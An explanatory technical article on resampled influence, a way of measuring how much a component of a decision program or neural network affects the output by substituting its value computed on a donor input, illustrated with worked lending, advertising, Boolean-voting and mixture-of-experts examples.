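# Measuring how much one component influences another's output by replacing its intermediate values

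## What does it mean for one part of a system to influence another?

Automated systems usually reach a result in stages. A lender's program calculates an applicant's ratio of debt to income and then compares it with a threshold. A language model passes a sentence through dozens of layers of arithmetic before it produces the next word. Resampled influence measures how much one stage matters. An analyst replaces the value that the stage produced on one input with the value it produces on another, randomly drawn input, runs the rest of the system, and records how often the output changes. The measure comes from research at Carnegie Mellon University on auditing automated decisions. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) defined it for a system's inputs, and *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) extended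 it to intermediate computations. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks use similar measures.

Consider a retailer with two adverts, one for baby products and one for camping gear, and a rule adapted from an example by Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues:

```
if purchases include prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion:
    if the customer usually looks at adverts: show the baby advert
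    otherwise: show the camping advert
otherwise:
    if the customer usually looks at adverts: show the camping advert
    otherwise: show the baby advert
```

The test on the first line is a component, an identifiable part of the computation that produces a value for later use. Its intermediate value is the value it produces for a given customer, either true or false. A downstream output of the test is anything the program later computes using that value. The final downstream output, the choice of advert, is the decision.

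### Correlation and influence

Two quantities correlate when learning one changes the probability of the other. Anyone with a log of past cases can check for a correlation without intervening in the system, but finding one doesn't show that the test matters, because two quantities can correlate even when the system doesn't use both of them.

Datta, Sen and Zick illustrate the problem with an imaginary moving company that uses a program to help with hiring. The program receives each applicant's age, gender, weight-lifting ability, marital status and education. Men in the applicant pool lift more on average, so gender correlates with lifting ability, and both correlate with getting the job. A log of decisions looks much the same whether the program uses gender or lifting ability. The difference matters in US discrimination law, where the company might be able to defend selecting by lifting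 ability as a business necessity.

In the example, the program approves 20% of the women who apply. The analyst replaces every woman's gender field with a random value and runs the program again, and the number of approvals does not change. Randomizing weight-lifting ability instead raises women's hiring by 20%. Datta, Sen and Zick do not specify whether that means a rise to 24% or to 40%, but the conclusion is the same either way. Hiring rises because the replacement values come from the whole pool of applicants, so many of the women receive a stronger person's score and the program approves more of them. The analyst concludes that lifting ability influences these decisions more than gender does, even though gender correlates with them.

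The same researchers made the comparison on real records by training classifiers to predict income from US census data, once with gender among the inputs and once without it. For the simplest type, logistic regression, withholding gender reduced its correlation with the prediction only from 0.218 to 0.215, while its measured influence fell from 0.036 to 0. On survey data about arrests among young Americans, the correlation for one type of classifier rose from 0.247 to 0.260 after they removed gender. Measured influence must be 0 when gender is withheld, since a program cannot depend on a field that it never receives. The correlation is nearly the same whether or not a classifier uses gender, because other fields carry much of the same information.

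Correlation can also miss a real influence. Suppose the first test in the retailer's rule is true for exactly the pregnant customers, and that half of the pregnant customers and half of the others usually look at adverts. The rule then gives the baby advert to half of each group, so the correlation between pregnancy and advert is zero. Yet flipping the test's value would switch the advert for every customer. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues devised this sort of case to show how a retailer could disguise such an influence. The retailer loses nothing by showing the wrong advert to customers who ignore adverts, so it can use them to cancel out the correlation.

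### Interventions

What the analyst did to the gender field is an intervention. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), to intervene on a variable is to set its value by a process that overrides whatever normally determines it, while every other dependence in the system stays as it was. The entry works through a gas grill with three equations:

- gas level = gas connected × knob setting
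- flame = gas level × igniter pressed
- how well the meat cooks = flame × meat on the grill

Suppose the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on. The flame is then 3, and the meat comes out well done. To intervene on the flame, we replace its equation with "flame = 1" and solve the system again. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because it is upstream of the flame.

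That last detail separates intervening from observing. Someone who saw a low flame would infer that the knob was probably low too, and a log of many barbecues would support that inference, but setting the flame by hand reveals nothing about the knob. To intervene, an analyst changes one value, holds the other inputs fixed and recomputes only what follows, so any change in the output is due to that value.

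The new value can come from another run of the same system. A post from the Stanford AI Lab describes a program that adds the first two of three numbers to get a subtotal, then adds the third. On the input 1, 3, 5, the subtotal is 4 and the output is 9. On the input 4, 5, 6, the subtotal is 9. Replacing the first run's subtotal with the second's changes the first run's output to 9 + 5 = 14. The input that supplies the replacement, here 4, 5, 6, is called the donor input.

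### Turning a component into an input

Gender is an input of the hiring program, so the analyst can overwrite it from outside. The retailer's test on purchases sits inside the program, and overwriting its value takes some notation. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues write a program p as a decomposition (p₁, u, p₂). Here p₁ is the component, and p₂ is the remaining program with a new variable, u, in the place where p₁ stood. Substituting p₁ for u gives back the original program. In the retailer's case p₁ is the test on purchases, and p₂ is the whole rule with its first line changed to "if u is true". In normal running,

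p(input) = p₂(input, p₁(input)).

An intervention gives p₂ the same input with some other value of u.

p₂ still has access to all the original inputs, including the purchases, so any later line of the program that used the purchases would still use the real ones. Changing u is therefore narrower than changing what the customer bought, and it can distinguish cases that look alike from outside. Suppose a second retailer picks its advert by checking for prenatal vitamins together with alcohol, a combination unrelated to pregnancy among its customers. For both retailers, purchase history influences the advert, and the advert is uncorrelated with pregnancy. But only the first retailer's program contains an intermediate value that amounts to a pregnancy test and changes the decision. Telling the two apart requires access to the code. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion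 paper, applies the same definitions to race.

### The components of a transformer

An analyst can overwrite the values of a neural network's parts, even though the network has no lines of code that correspond to tests on purchases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, as the main subject of research on the internal mechanisms of networks. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and maintains a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its results back to it.

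Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information from one token position to another, and a layer has several heads that run side by side. An MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. The residual stream does no processing of its own. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out, it is simply the sum of the token's initial encoding and everything that the layers so far have written. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, with h for the stream and ℓ for the number of the layer,

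hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ),

where h′ₗ is the stream after the layer's attention heads have written to it. (The formula leaves out a step that rescales the stream before each component uses it.) An activation is the number or list of numbers that some part of a network produces on a given input, in other words an intermediate value. After the last layer the network converts the stream into logits, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes as scores, or unnormalised probabilities, for which token comes next.

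The same decomposition applies to a single attention head, where u is the vector the head adds to the stream, p₁ is the computation that produces it, and p₂ is the rest of the network, with a gap where the vector went in. (The earlier layers belong to both p₁ and p₂, since p₂ also uses their results.) Because the stream is a sum, an analyst can subtract the head's vector, add a different one, and rerun everything downstream. The other heads in the same layer keep their values, but those of the following MLP block and all later layers may change. An analyst can also choose components other than heads and MLP blocks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts any place where computation happens as a component, down to a single neuron in an MLP block or one position in the residual stream.

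A retailer's program shows one advert or the other, so a change of output is easy to recognise. A language model's output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and an intervention may shift those probabilities without altering which token comes first. For such outputs researchers often use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution Q lies from another, P:

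KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log (P(t) / Q(t)),

with the sum running over all tokens t. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

Correlation can mislead in networks as it does in the hiring example. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input or of the network's behaviour from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, which is a correlation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested whether the features a probe relies on also drive the output of a model that judges factual statements either truthfully or deceptively. It broke the model's activations down into features and ranked them twice, by how heavily a probe relied on them and by how strongly small changes to them would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Many of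 the features the probe relied on mainly reflected information and did little to drive the answer. A smaller set mattered to both the probe and the model, so a probe may still be a useful starting point for finding features that influence the output.

### The yes-or-no definition

The simplest definition of influence treats it as something that a value either has or lacks. Take a function f(x, y), where x is the value in question and y stands for all the other inputs. Then x is influential if and only if there are values x₁, x₂ and y such that

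f(x₁, y) ≠ f(x₂, y).

Using the same y on both sides holds the other inputs fixed. A decomposition (p₁, u, p₂) is influential when u is influential in p₂ in this sense. The retailer's test passes for any customer y. In the gas grill, the gas level influences the flame even though it makes no difference while nobody presses the igniter, because it only has to matter at one igniter setting.

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues note that the definition matches what computer scientists call interference in the study of information flow. Researchers in that field typically want to guarantee that a secret cannot affect anything an outsider sees. One leak breaks the guarantee, however rare the input that triggers it, so a single case should be enough to satisfy the definition.

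The same feature makes the definition too weak for judging how much a component matters. A lender's program might ignore gender except for applicants over the age of 110 who hold exactly seventeen credit cards. Gender counts as influential in that program, just as it does in one that uses gender in every decision. The hiring experiment could not even establish whether gender is influential, since gender might matter for some kind of applicant who never appeared in the pool. The definition is even less informative for a neural network. Logits vary continuously, and almost any change to almost any head's activation will move some logit slightly, so nearly every component would count as influential. An auditor wants to know how often a component's value makes a difference on the inputs the system is likely to receive, which requires a probability distribution over those inputs.

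## How does resampling turn influence into a number?

Datta, Sen and Zick took that distribution from the people whom the system actually judges. Their family of measures, Quantitative Input Influence, starts from a quantity of interest, a number that describes how the system treats some population. In the moving-company example it was the share of women whom the program approves, and the analyst measured it before and after randomizing a field. The field's influence is the difference between the two results:

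ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ).

The Greek letter ι (iota) stands for influence, i for the field and Q for the quantity of interest. X is a random applicant, U is a second applicant drawn independently from the same population, and X₋ᵢUᵢ is applicant X with field i copied from U. The copied value follows the field's marginal distribution, which is how often each value occurs among all applicants, regardless of their other fields. After lifting ability is redrawn, a woman is as likely as a man to have any given lifting score, so gender and lifting ability are no longer correlated.

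By this formula, gender has an influence of 0 in the example. Lifting ability has a negative influence, because the formula subtracts the new, higher approval rate from the old one.

An analyst can also measure influence on other quantities. To study disparities, Datta, Sen and Zick use the gap between a group's approval rate and everyone else's. A US rule of thumb for employment compares the same two rates as a ratio, which should be at least 80%. However, this ratio becomes unstable when the system approves few people. To find out why one person got a loan and another didn't, the analyst can replace one person's values with the other's instead of drawing replacements from the whole population.

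### Counting changed decisions

A rate can stay the same while many individual decisions change, because people who gain approval offset people who lose it. Datta, Sen and Zick deal with this by letting Q be the probability that a particular applicant x gets the decision c(x) that the system really gave them. On the original inputs that probability is 1. After the redraw it is the chance that the decision stays the same, so the difference is the chance that it changes:

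1 − Pr[c(x₋ᵢUᵢ) = c(x)] = Pr[c(x₋ᵢUᵢ) ≠ c(x)].

Averaging this over all applicants gives a single number for the field. It can't be negative, since a lost job and a gained job both count as a change.

Datta, Sen and Zick describe the result as the probability that the field is pivotal for the decision. Usually, a component is called pivotal on an input if changing its value alone could change the output. A random redraw may not pick a value that changes the output, and may even return the original value, so the measured probability can be well below the share of applicants for whom the field is pivotal in the usual sense.

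For components, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues take a decomposition (p₁, u, p₂) and define the influence of p₁ as

ι(p₁, p₂) = E Pr[p₂(X, p₁(X)) ≠ p₂(X, p₁(X′))],

where E is the average over pairs of inputs X and X′, both drawn independently from the population. X is the input whose decision is at stake, and X′ is the donor input. The left of the ≠ sign is the program's normal run. On the right, p₂ receives the same X with the component's value on X′.

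Pr is the probability that the two outputs differ for a given pair. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so this probability is either 0 or 1. It can be in between only if the program makes random choices of its own. The definition allows for such programs, but Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues tested only deterministic ones.

For a deterministic program the procedure is:

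1. Draw an input X, run the program on it and keep the output.
2. Draw a donor input X′ and run only the component p₁ on it.
3. Run p₂ on X with u set to the donor's value.
4. Record 1 if the output differs from the one in step 1, and 0 if it doesn't.

The average of these ones and zeros over many pairs estimates the resampled influence. If p₁ only reads one input field, and p₂ doesn't use that field in any other way, the result is the averaged measure for input fields.

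### The influence of an income test

Suppose a lender uses this rule:

```
if income is high: approve
otherwise:
    if the savings check passes: approve
    otherwise: reject
```

Among the lender's applicants, 60% have a high income. Of the other 40%, a quarter pass the savings check, so the lender approves 70% of all applicants. The program normally skips the savings check for high-income applicants, but replacing an applicant's value with a donor's can make the program run it, and 75% of high-income applicants would pass.

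The component p₁ is the income test, and p₂ is the same rule with "if u is true" as its first line. Anyone who passes the savings check gets approval whatever the value of u. For anyone who fails it, the decision depends entirely on u. The applicants therefore fall into four groups:

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Real decision | Donor who would change it | Chance of that donor | Contribution to ι |
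|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, would pass savings check | 0.45 | Approve | None | – | 0 |
| High income, would fail savings check | 0.15 | Approve | Low income | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| Low income, passes savings check | 0.10 | Approve | None | – | 0 |
| Low income, fails savings check | 0.30 | Reject | High income | 0.6 | 0.18 |

The influence of the income test is

0.15 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.24.

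Replacing the test's value with a random applicant's value changes the decision 24% of the time. In 18% of cases a rejected applicant is approved, and in 6% an approved applicant is rejected. If the analyst had measured the overall approval rate instead, these changes would have partly cancelled, and the rate would have risen by only 12 points, from 70% to 82%.

### The ceiling

In a deterministic program, swapping in the donor's value can change the output only if it differs from the original value, because otherwise p₂ runs twice on identical arguments. So ι can't exceed Pr[p₁(X) ≠ p₁(X′)]. For a test that splits applicants 60 to 40, this limit is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so the first test's influence of 0.24 is half the limit.

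Write q_v for the probability that the component produces the value v. Two independent draws both produce v with probability q_v², so they agree on some value with probability Σ q_v², and

ι ≤ 1 − Σ q_v².

For the income test, this ceiling is 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48. For any yes/no component that returns "yes" with probability q, it is 2q(1 − q), which reaches its maximum of 0.5 at q = 0.5. A component with ten equally likely values has a ceiling of 0.9. An attention head produces a long list of numbers that almost never repeats exactly, so its ceiling is nearly 1.

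Raw influences are therefore awkward to compare across different kinds of components. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues count a component as influential if ι exceeds a threshold between 0 and 1 set by the auditor. With a threshold of 0.5, no yes/no test in a deterministic program could count as influential, even if it determined every decision by itself.

Dividing by the ceiling removes this limit. The decision can't change unless the value does, so the quotient is the chance that the decision changes when the value changes. For the income test it is 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.5.

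The division also discards how often the component's value varies from one input to the next. Suppose a different lender rejects anyone on a sanctions list. One applicant in a thousand is on the list, and 70% of applicants, listed or not, would otherwise get a loan. The list check has a ceiling of 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.002, and an influence of about 0.0014. Dividing the influence by the ceiling gives 0.7. The undivided influence, 0.0014, is the right number for explaining why this lender's decisions differ, because the list accounts for hardly any of the differences. The 0.7 is more informative for someone who has just been added to the list by mistake.

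### Flipping a bit

Counting changed outputs after a random replacement predates the work on automated decisions and comes from the study of Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are all bits. The standard measure there flips a bit instead of replacing it with a value from a donor. Bun (2022), in *Influence and Stability*, calls a bit pivotal at an input if flipping it changes the function's output. The bit's influence is the probability that it is pivotal at a random input, where every bit is an independent fair coin toss. The textbook *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Percolation* traces the idea to political science, where the Banzhaf power index measures the power of individual voters, and before that to the work of L. Penrose.

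Suppose three people each toss a coin to decide their vote, and the majority wins. Flipping one person's vote changes the result only when the other two disagree, which happens half the time, so each voter's flip influence is 0.5. A formula in O'Donnell's textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2021) gives an influence of about 0.08 for each of 101 voters.

Resampling a vote means tossing that voter's coin again. The new toss matches the old one half the time, so the resampled influence is half the flip influence, or 0.25 with three voters. Biswas and Sarkar (2021), in *Influence of a Set of Variables on a Boolean Function*, compare several definitions of influence for groups of bits. One of them, from Fischer and colleagues (2002) and Blais (2009), has the same form as the formula for ι, with a second random input as the donor. They confirm that this definition gives half the flip influence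 for a single bit.

The factor of a half holds for independent, fair bits, which real components rarely are. Flipping the result of the income test changes the decision for everyone who fails or would fail the savings check, which is 45% of applicants. The resampled influence is 0.24, slightly more than half of 0.45.

Dividing by the ceiling doesn't recover the flip influence here either, since it gives 0.5. The two measures weight the applicants differently. The test's value matters for 25% of high-income applicants and 75% of the others. Resampling pairs a high-income applicant with a low-income donor exactly as often as the reverse (0.6 × 0.4 either way), so the divided figure is the plain average of 25% and 75%. Flipping counts each applicant once, so it gives the 25% more weight because more applicants have high incomes.

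Flipping is simpler, and for a yes/no test it may be closer to what an auditor means by "would it have mattered?" But there is no obvious way to flip a value that isn't binary, such as the list of numbers that an attention head writes to the residual stream. Resampling works on any kind of value because the replacement comes from a second input.

### Outputs that are numbers

Counting changes suits a decision such as approve or reject. If the output is a number, say a predicted income, almost any replacement will shift it a little, and ι will be close to 1 for nearly every component the model uses. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, therefore replaced the count with the average squared change:

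E[(Ŷ(X) − Ŷ′(X, P(X′)))²].

Ŷ is the model's prediction, P is the component, and Ŷ′ is the rest of the model, in the role of p₂. Their models are linear, which means that the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. A component is any part of that sum, including a fraction of a term. Swapping in the donor's value leaves the rest of the sum alone, so the prediction moves by exactly P(X′) − P(X). The average square of the difference between two independent draws is twice their variance. Yeom and colleagues drop the factor of two and divide by the variance of the prediction:

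influence of P = Var(P) / Var(Ŷ).

Variance is the only measure of influence, up to a constant factor, that satisfies three natural conditions. One is that the combined influence of uncorrelated components equals the sum of their individual influences.

The whole model has an influence of 1, but a part of it can have more. Suppose a model predicts a household's saving as income minus spending, where each has a variance of 100 and their covariance is 90. The prediction then has a variance of 100 + 100 − 2 × 90 = 20, and the influence of the income term is 100 / 20 = 5. Changes in income and spending usually mostly cancel, but a random donor's income doesn't match the household's spending, so the swap changes the prediction by far more than it usually varies.

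Scientists who work with simulations have a closely related measure. They want to know how much each uncertain input contributes to the uncertainty of the result, and many of them use the total-order Sobol index. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, define it for independent inputs as

Tᵢ = E[Var(y | all inputs except i)] / Var(y).

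The total-order index of input i is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when every other input is fixed. Jansen's method estimates it by drawing two sets of inputs, copying input i from one to the other, and dividing half the average squared change in the output by the output's variance. This is the resampling procedure with squared changes in place of counts. Puy and colleagues compared eight estimators on randomly generated test functions, and Jansen's was among the most accurate both at ranking the inputs and at approximating the true indices.

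If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, every changed decision has a squared change of 1, and Jansen's formula becomes ι / (2 Var(y)). The lender approves 70% of applicants, so the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the income test's score is 0.24 / 0.42, or about 0.57.

The definition of Tᵢ gives a different answer here because income and savings are correlated. With the savings result fixed, the decision varies with income only for the 45% of applicants who fail the savings check. A third of those have high incomes, so the expected variance is 0.45 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.10, and dividing by 0.21 gives about 0.48. This calculation uses the actual distribution of income among people who fail the check, whereas resampling pairs their savings with the income of any applicant. The two methods agree when the inputs are independent, which is common in simulation studies, where the analyst chooses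 the distributions, but much less common in data on loan applicants.

### How many pairs are enough?

To compute ι exactly on a dataset, the analyst pairs every input with every donor. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues used census data with about 48,000 rows, which makes 2.3 billion pairs. A component with few possible values needs much less work. For the income test, the analyst can run p₂ on each applicant once with u true and once with u false, then weight any change in the output by the number of donors that would supply that value. With this and other shortcuts, the running time of the researchers' method grew in proportion to the size of the dataset for decision trees and random forests. Logistic regression didn't benefit from the shortcuts, so its running time grew with the square of the dataset's size.

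The alternative is to draw n random pairs and accept some error. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its true mean. If ι̂ is the estimate, then

Pr[|ι̂ − ι| ≥ α] ≤ 2 exp(−2nα²).

To keep the probability of an error of size α or more down to β, it is enough that

n ≥ ln(2/β) / (2α²).

For an error of 0.02 and a failure probability of 0.05, that comes to 4,612 pairs. Halving the error takes four times as many pairs. With the error still at 0.02, cutting the failure probability from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the number only to 7,490.

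Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues print this formula correctly but swap α and β when explaining it, calling β the error and α the probability. A reader who followed that explanation would draw only 922 pairs for the same target. In the loan example, the estimate would then be off by more than 0.02 roughly 15% of the time instead of at most 5%. Datta, Sen and Zick had stated the rule correctly in 2016.

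Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it holds whatever the true influence is. For an influence near 0.24, the usual normal approximation gives a requirement of only about 1,750 pairs. The formula doesn't include the dataset's size, so a few thousand pairs work as well for a million applicants as for ten thousand. But the guarantee covers only the influence across the dataset that supplies the pairs. If the lender's records are unrepresentative of its future applicants, drawing more pairs from them won't make the estimate accurate for those applicants.

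An error of 0.02 is also far too coarse for the sanctions list, whose influence is 0.0014. Getting within 0.0005 with this method would take about 7.4 million pairs, nearly all of them wasted on two applicants who are both off the list. A better method is to calculate the ceiling first, which requires running only p₁, and then draw only pairs in which the component's values differ. The influence is the share of those pairs that change the decision, multiplied by the ceiling. With 4,612 such pairs, the share is accurate to within 0.02 and the influence to within 0.00004, at the same 95% confidence.

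## What if the component does not run on a given input?

An input reaches a component if the program has to evaluate the component to compute the output for that input. In the lender's program, every applicant reaches the income test, but only the 40% with low incomes reach the savings check, because the program approves everyone else without checking their savings.

Suppose an analyst replaces u, the result of the savings check, for a high-income applicant. The program never reads u for this applicant, so the decision stays the same. In any decomposition, p₂ does the same thing for every value of u until it first reads u. If a run finishes without reading u, replacing u cannot change the output, so that input contributes zero to the influence.

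In an appendix, Datta and colleagues use this fact to split the definition of influence by whether X reaches p₁. The part for inputs that don't reach it is zero, which leaves

ι = Pr(X reaches p₁) × E[Pr(p(X) ≠ p₂(X, Y)) | X reaches p₁].

Y is the component's value on the donor input, p₁(X′). The condition applies only to X, so donors still come from the whole population, including people for whom the component does not run.

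### Saving work

The split also reduces the amount of computation. For a dataset of D inputs and a program of size p, running the program on all D² pairs of inputs takes on the order of p·D² steps. If the component has only k possible values, running p₂ once per value instead of once per donor reduces this to about k·p·D.

With a yes/no component (k = 2), the 48,000 rows of census data need at most 96,000 runs, or 38,400 if only 40% of the rows reach the component. The count is low mainly because k is small, since skipping inputs that don't reach the component only removes a fixed share of the runs. Logistic regression gains little because its components are parts of a weighted sum. Nearly every row can give a different sum, so k may be almost as large as D.

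Checking which inputs reach a test saves more work when an auditor measures every test in a large decision tree. If each test sends about half of its inputs each way, a test ten levels down receives about one input in a thousand. The tests on each level split the D inputs among them, so the auditor can find which inputs reach which tests in about D·log D steps for the whole tree.

### The influence of the savings check

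A quarter of the applicants who reach the savings check pass it, and three-quarters fail. Across all applicants, 55% would pass, because the check would also pass 75% of the high-income applicants if the program ran it on them. An applicant who passed loses the loan if the donor fails, and an applicant who failed gains it if the donor passes. Among those who reach the check, the chance of a changed decision is

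0.25 × 0.45 + 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.525,

and the influence of the check is 0.4 × 0.525 = 0.21.

Suppose the analyst draws donors only from the applicants who reach the check. These donors pass only 25% of the time, so the chance of a change is

0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375,

and the influence is 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.15.

The results differ because most donors in the first calculation have high incomes. The program never runs the savings check on these people, so the analyst has to run it separately to get their results. The extra 0.06 comes from including these results, which the lender's program never produces.

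Whether this is a problem depends on the component. Datta and colleagues tested decision trees, random forests and logistic regression on tabular data. A test in a decision tree compares a few fields with fixed numbers, so it can be evaluated on every complete row, even rows on which the program skips it. Other components cannot be evaluated on some inputs. For example, the lender might never collect bank statements from high-income applicants, or a program might calculate the ratio of income to debt only for applicants with debts, to avoid dividing by zero.

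If the high-income applicants' results are missing, the analyst can still put limits on the influence. It is 0.12 if none of these applicants would pass the check (10% of all donors pass) and 0.24 if all of them would (70% pass). Alternatively, the analyst can restrict the donors to applicants with results and report 0.15, which requires no guesses.

A component can also return a well-defined but unrealistic value. A check for savings of £5,000 might separate careful from careless borrowers among people on low wages but be almost meaningless for a surgeon. The program will still accept the surgeon's result as a donor value. The restricted figure is safer for describing how the lender's existing decisions depend on the check, because it uses only results that the check produces in practice.

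### When the replaced component decides what runs

The income test is a guard, meaning its value determines whether another part of the program runs. Replacing a guard's value can therefore change which components run on an input. In 24% of pairs, a high-income applicant gets a low-income donor's value, so the program runs a savings check it would normally skip. In another 24%, the reverse happens, and the program skips a check it would normally run.

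So the income test's influence of 0.24 also relies on savings results that the program never computes. Without data on high-income applicants' savings, the influence could be anywhere from 0.18, if all of them would pass the savings check, to 0.42, if none would. Restricting the donors doesn't help here, because the missing result belongs to the applicant whose decision is being recomputed. The analyst has to collect the data, report the range, or count only the rejected applicants who would gain approval, which gives 0.18.

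### Overall and conditional influence

The savings check has an overall influence of 0.21 and a conditional influence of 0.525 among applicants who reach it. The overall figure is the better guide to what drives the lender's decisions as a whole. The conditional figure is more useful to an applicant with a low income, because it measures how much the check influences decisions for those who reach it.

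The gap between conditional and overall influence is much larger for a component that rarely runs but determines the output when it does. Suppose another lender runs a fraud test on one application in a thousand. The test would pass half of all applications, and its result is the final decision for those that reach it. Its conditional influence is 0.5, but its overall influence is 0.0005. A random sample of 4,612 pairs is enough to measure overall influence to within 0.02, but it would include only about five applications that reach the test. To measure the conditional influence, the analyst should draw X only from applications that reach the test.

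Dividing by the ceiling doesn't solve this problem. It helped with the sanctions list because the program checks the list for everyone and nearly always gets the same answer. The fraud test's answers vary a lot across the population, so its ceiling is 0.5, and dividing by that only raises 0.0005 to 0.001. Conditional influence can also exceed the ceiling, as it does for the savings check, whose ceiling is 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495. This happens because the ceiling is calculated as if X and the donor came from the same population, but the applicants who reach the check mostly fail it and the donors mostly pass.

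An engineer who wants to delete the fraud test needs both numbers, because deleting it would change very few decisions, but those few may include most of the fraud.

Conditional influence has a weakness of its own, which is that it depends on how the programmer wrote the program. Let g be 1 for a high-income applicant and 0 for anyone else. Let a be 1, for approval, and let b be 1 if the savings check passes and 0 if it fails. The lender could replace its branching rule with a formula:

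decision = g·a + (1 − g)·b.

The formula gives every applicant the same decision as before, but the program now evaluates b for everyone and multiplies it by zero for high-income applicants. The savings check's overall influence is still 0.21, since the same replacements change the same decisions. Its conditional influence falls from 0.525 to 0.21 because every applicant now reaches the check.

The version with restricted donors also changes, rising from 0.15 to 0.21, because the restriction no longer excludes anyone. Of the figures for the savings check, only the overall influence with donors from the whole population is the same for both programs. This is a good reason to define influence that way, despite the unrealistic values. An auditor who wants the conditional figure can condition on the applicant's income instead of on whether the check runs, which gives 0.525 for both programs.

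### Three kinds of zero

One reason a component's influence may be zero is that the program never reaches it. If the lender takes applications only from adults, no applicant reaches a branch for people under 18. The branch's overall influence is then zero, but its conditional influence is undefined because there are no cases to average. The lender's data don't show what the branch would do if a 17-year-old applied.

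The program may also run the component but ignore its value. For example, after a faulty edit, the program might still run the savings check but approve the loan whether the applicant passes or fails. Deleting the check would then not change the decision for any applicant.

The component may also have duplicates. Suppose the program runs three identical copies of the savings check and follows the majority. Replacing one copy's value never changes the majority, so each copy has an influence of zero. Replacing all three values with the same donor's value gives an influence of 0.21. An analyst can tell these cases apart by counting how many inputs reach the component and then replacing suspected duplicates together.

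Software testers deal with a similar problem, because a program can contain a fault and still pass every test. *PIE* (Voas, 1992) introduced a technique that estimates the probabilities that a section of a program runs (execution), that it affects the program's data (infection), and that the affected data change the output (propagation).

*Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research* (Voas and Miller) explains how to estimate the probabilities of execution, infection and propagation. For execution, the tester adds a print command at the chosen location and counts the inputs that trigger it. For infection, the tester slightly changes the code there and compares the data it produces with the original's. The tester counts only the times the location runs, so if it runs 1,000 times and the data differ in 345 of them, the estimate is 0.345. For propagation, the tester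 pauses the program just after the location, overwrites a variable with a random value and lets the program continue. If the output changes in 3 of 10 attempts, the estimate is 0.3.

The propagation step closely resembles resampling, except that a random number generator supplies the new value instead of a donor input. Resampled influence also splits into the same stages:

ι = Pr(reached) × Pr(value differs | reached) × Pr(output changes | value differs and reached).

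For the savings check this is 0.4 × 0.525 × 1 = 0.21, and for the income test it is 1 × 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.24. The savings check loses influence mainly because many applicants never reach it, and the income test partly because half of the changed values don't affect the decision.

A component that the program never reaches fails at execution. One that returns the same value for everybody fails at infection. Ignored and duplicated components both fail at propagation, so you can't tell them apart by stage alone.

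Voas and Miller treat low scores as a warning, because a fault in a location where errors rarely affect the output can survive a long series of random tests. They recommend checking such code by other means, such as proving it correct. An auditor should be similarly careful about a component with low influence, especially if the system will later receive different inputs.

### Networks that skip most of their parts

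In an ordinary transformer, every attention head and MLP block runs on every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller sub-networks, called experts, in place of an MLP block, and runs only a few of them on each token. In the standard design, described in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a router scores each expert using the token's vector, and the k highest-scoring experts run. The router converts their scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of these experts' outputs. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each layer and runs 8 of them on each token.

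The sum is similar to g·a + (1 − g)·b, except that the network skips terms with zero weight to save time. If a Qwen3 layer used its experts equally, each would run on 6.25% of tokens. For a change to the output at a single token, an expert's influence could then be at most 0.0625, however much it mattered on the tokens that reached it.

Choosing where donors come from is also harder than it was for the lender. Yoon and colleagues point out that an expert's output has no effect on the training loss for tokens that the router sends elsewhere. Training therefore never adjusts the expert to be useful on those tokens. Drawing donors from all tokens includes the expert's outputs on many inputs it wasn't trained for, while drawing them only from tokens that the router sends to it excludes those outputs. Because the router is a guard, replacing any value that feeds into it may also change which experts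 run, so an intervention in an early layer can alter the choice of experts in every later layer.

### Four interventions on an expert

Researchers have intervened on experts in several ways, and a small example shows how much the choice of method can matter. Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two of them on each token. For one token, the exponentials of the router's scores are 3 for expert A, 2 for B, 1 for C and less than 1 for D, so A and B run with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Real experts output vectors, but suppose for simplicity that A outputs 10, B outputs 5, and C would output 8 if it ran.

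| Intervention | Output of the layer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 |
| Set A's output to zero | 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2 |
| Mask A, so that C takes its place | 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 8 = 6 |
| Swap in A's weighted output from another token, say 3 | 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Force C to run instead of B | 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 8 = 9.5 |

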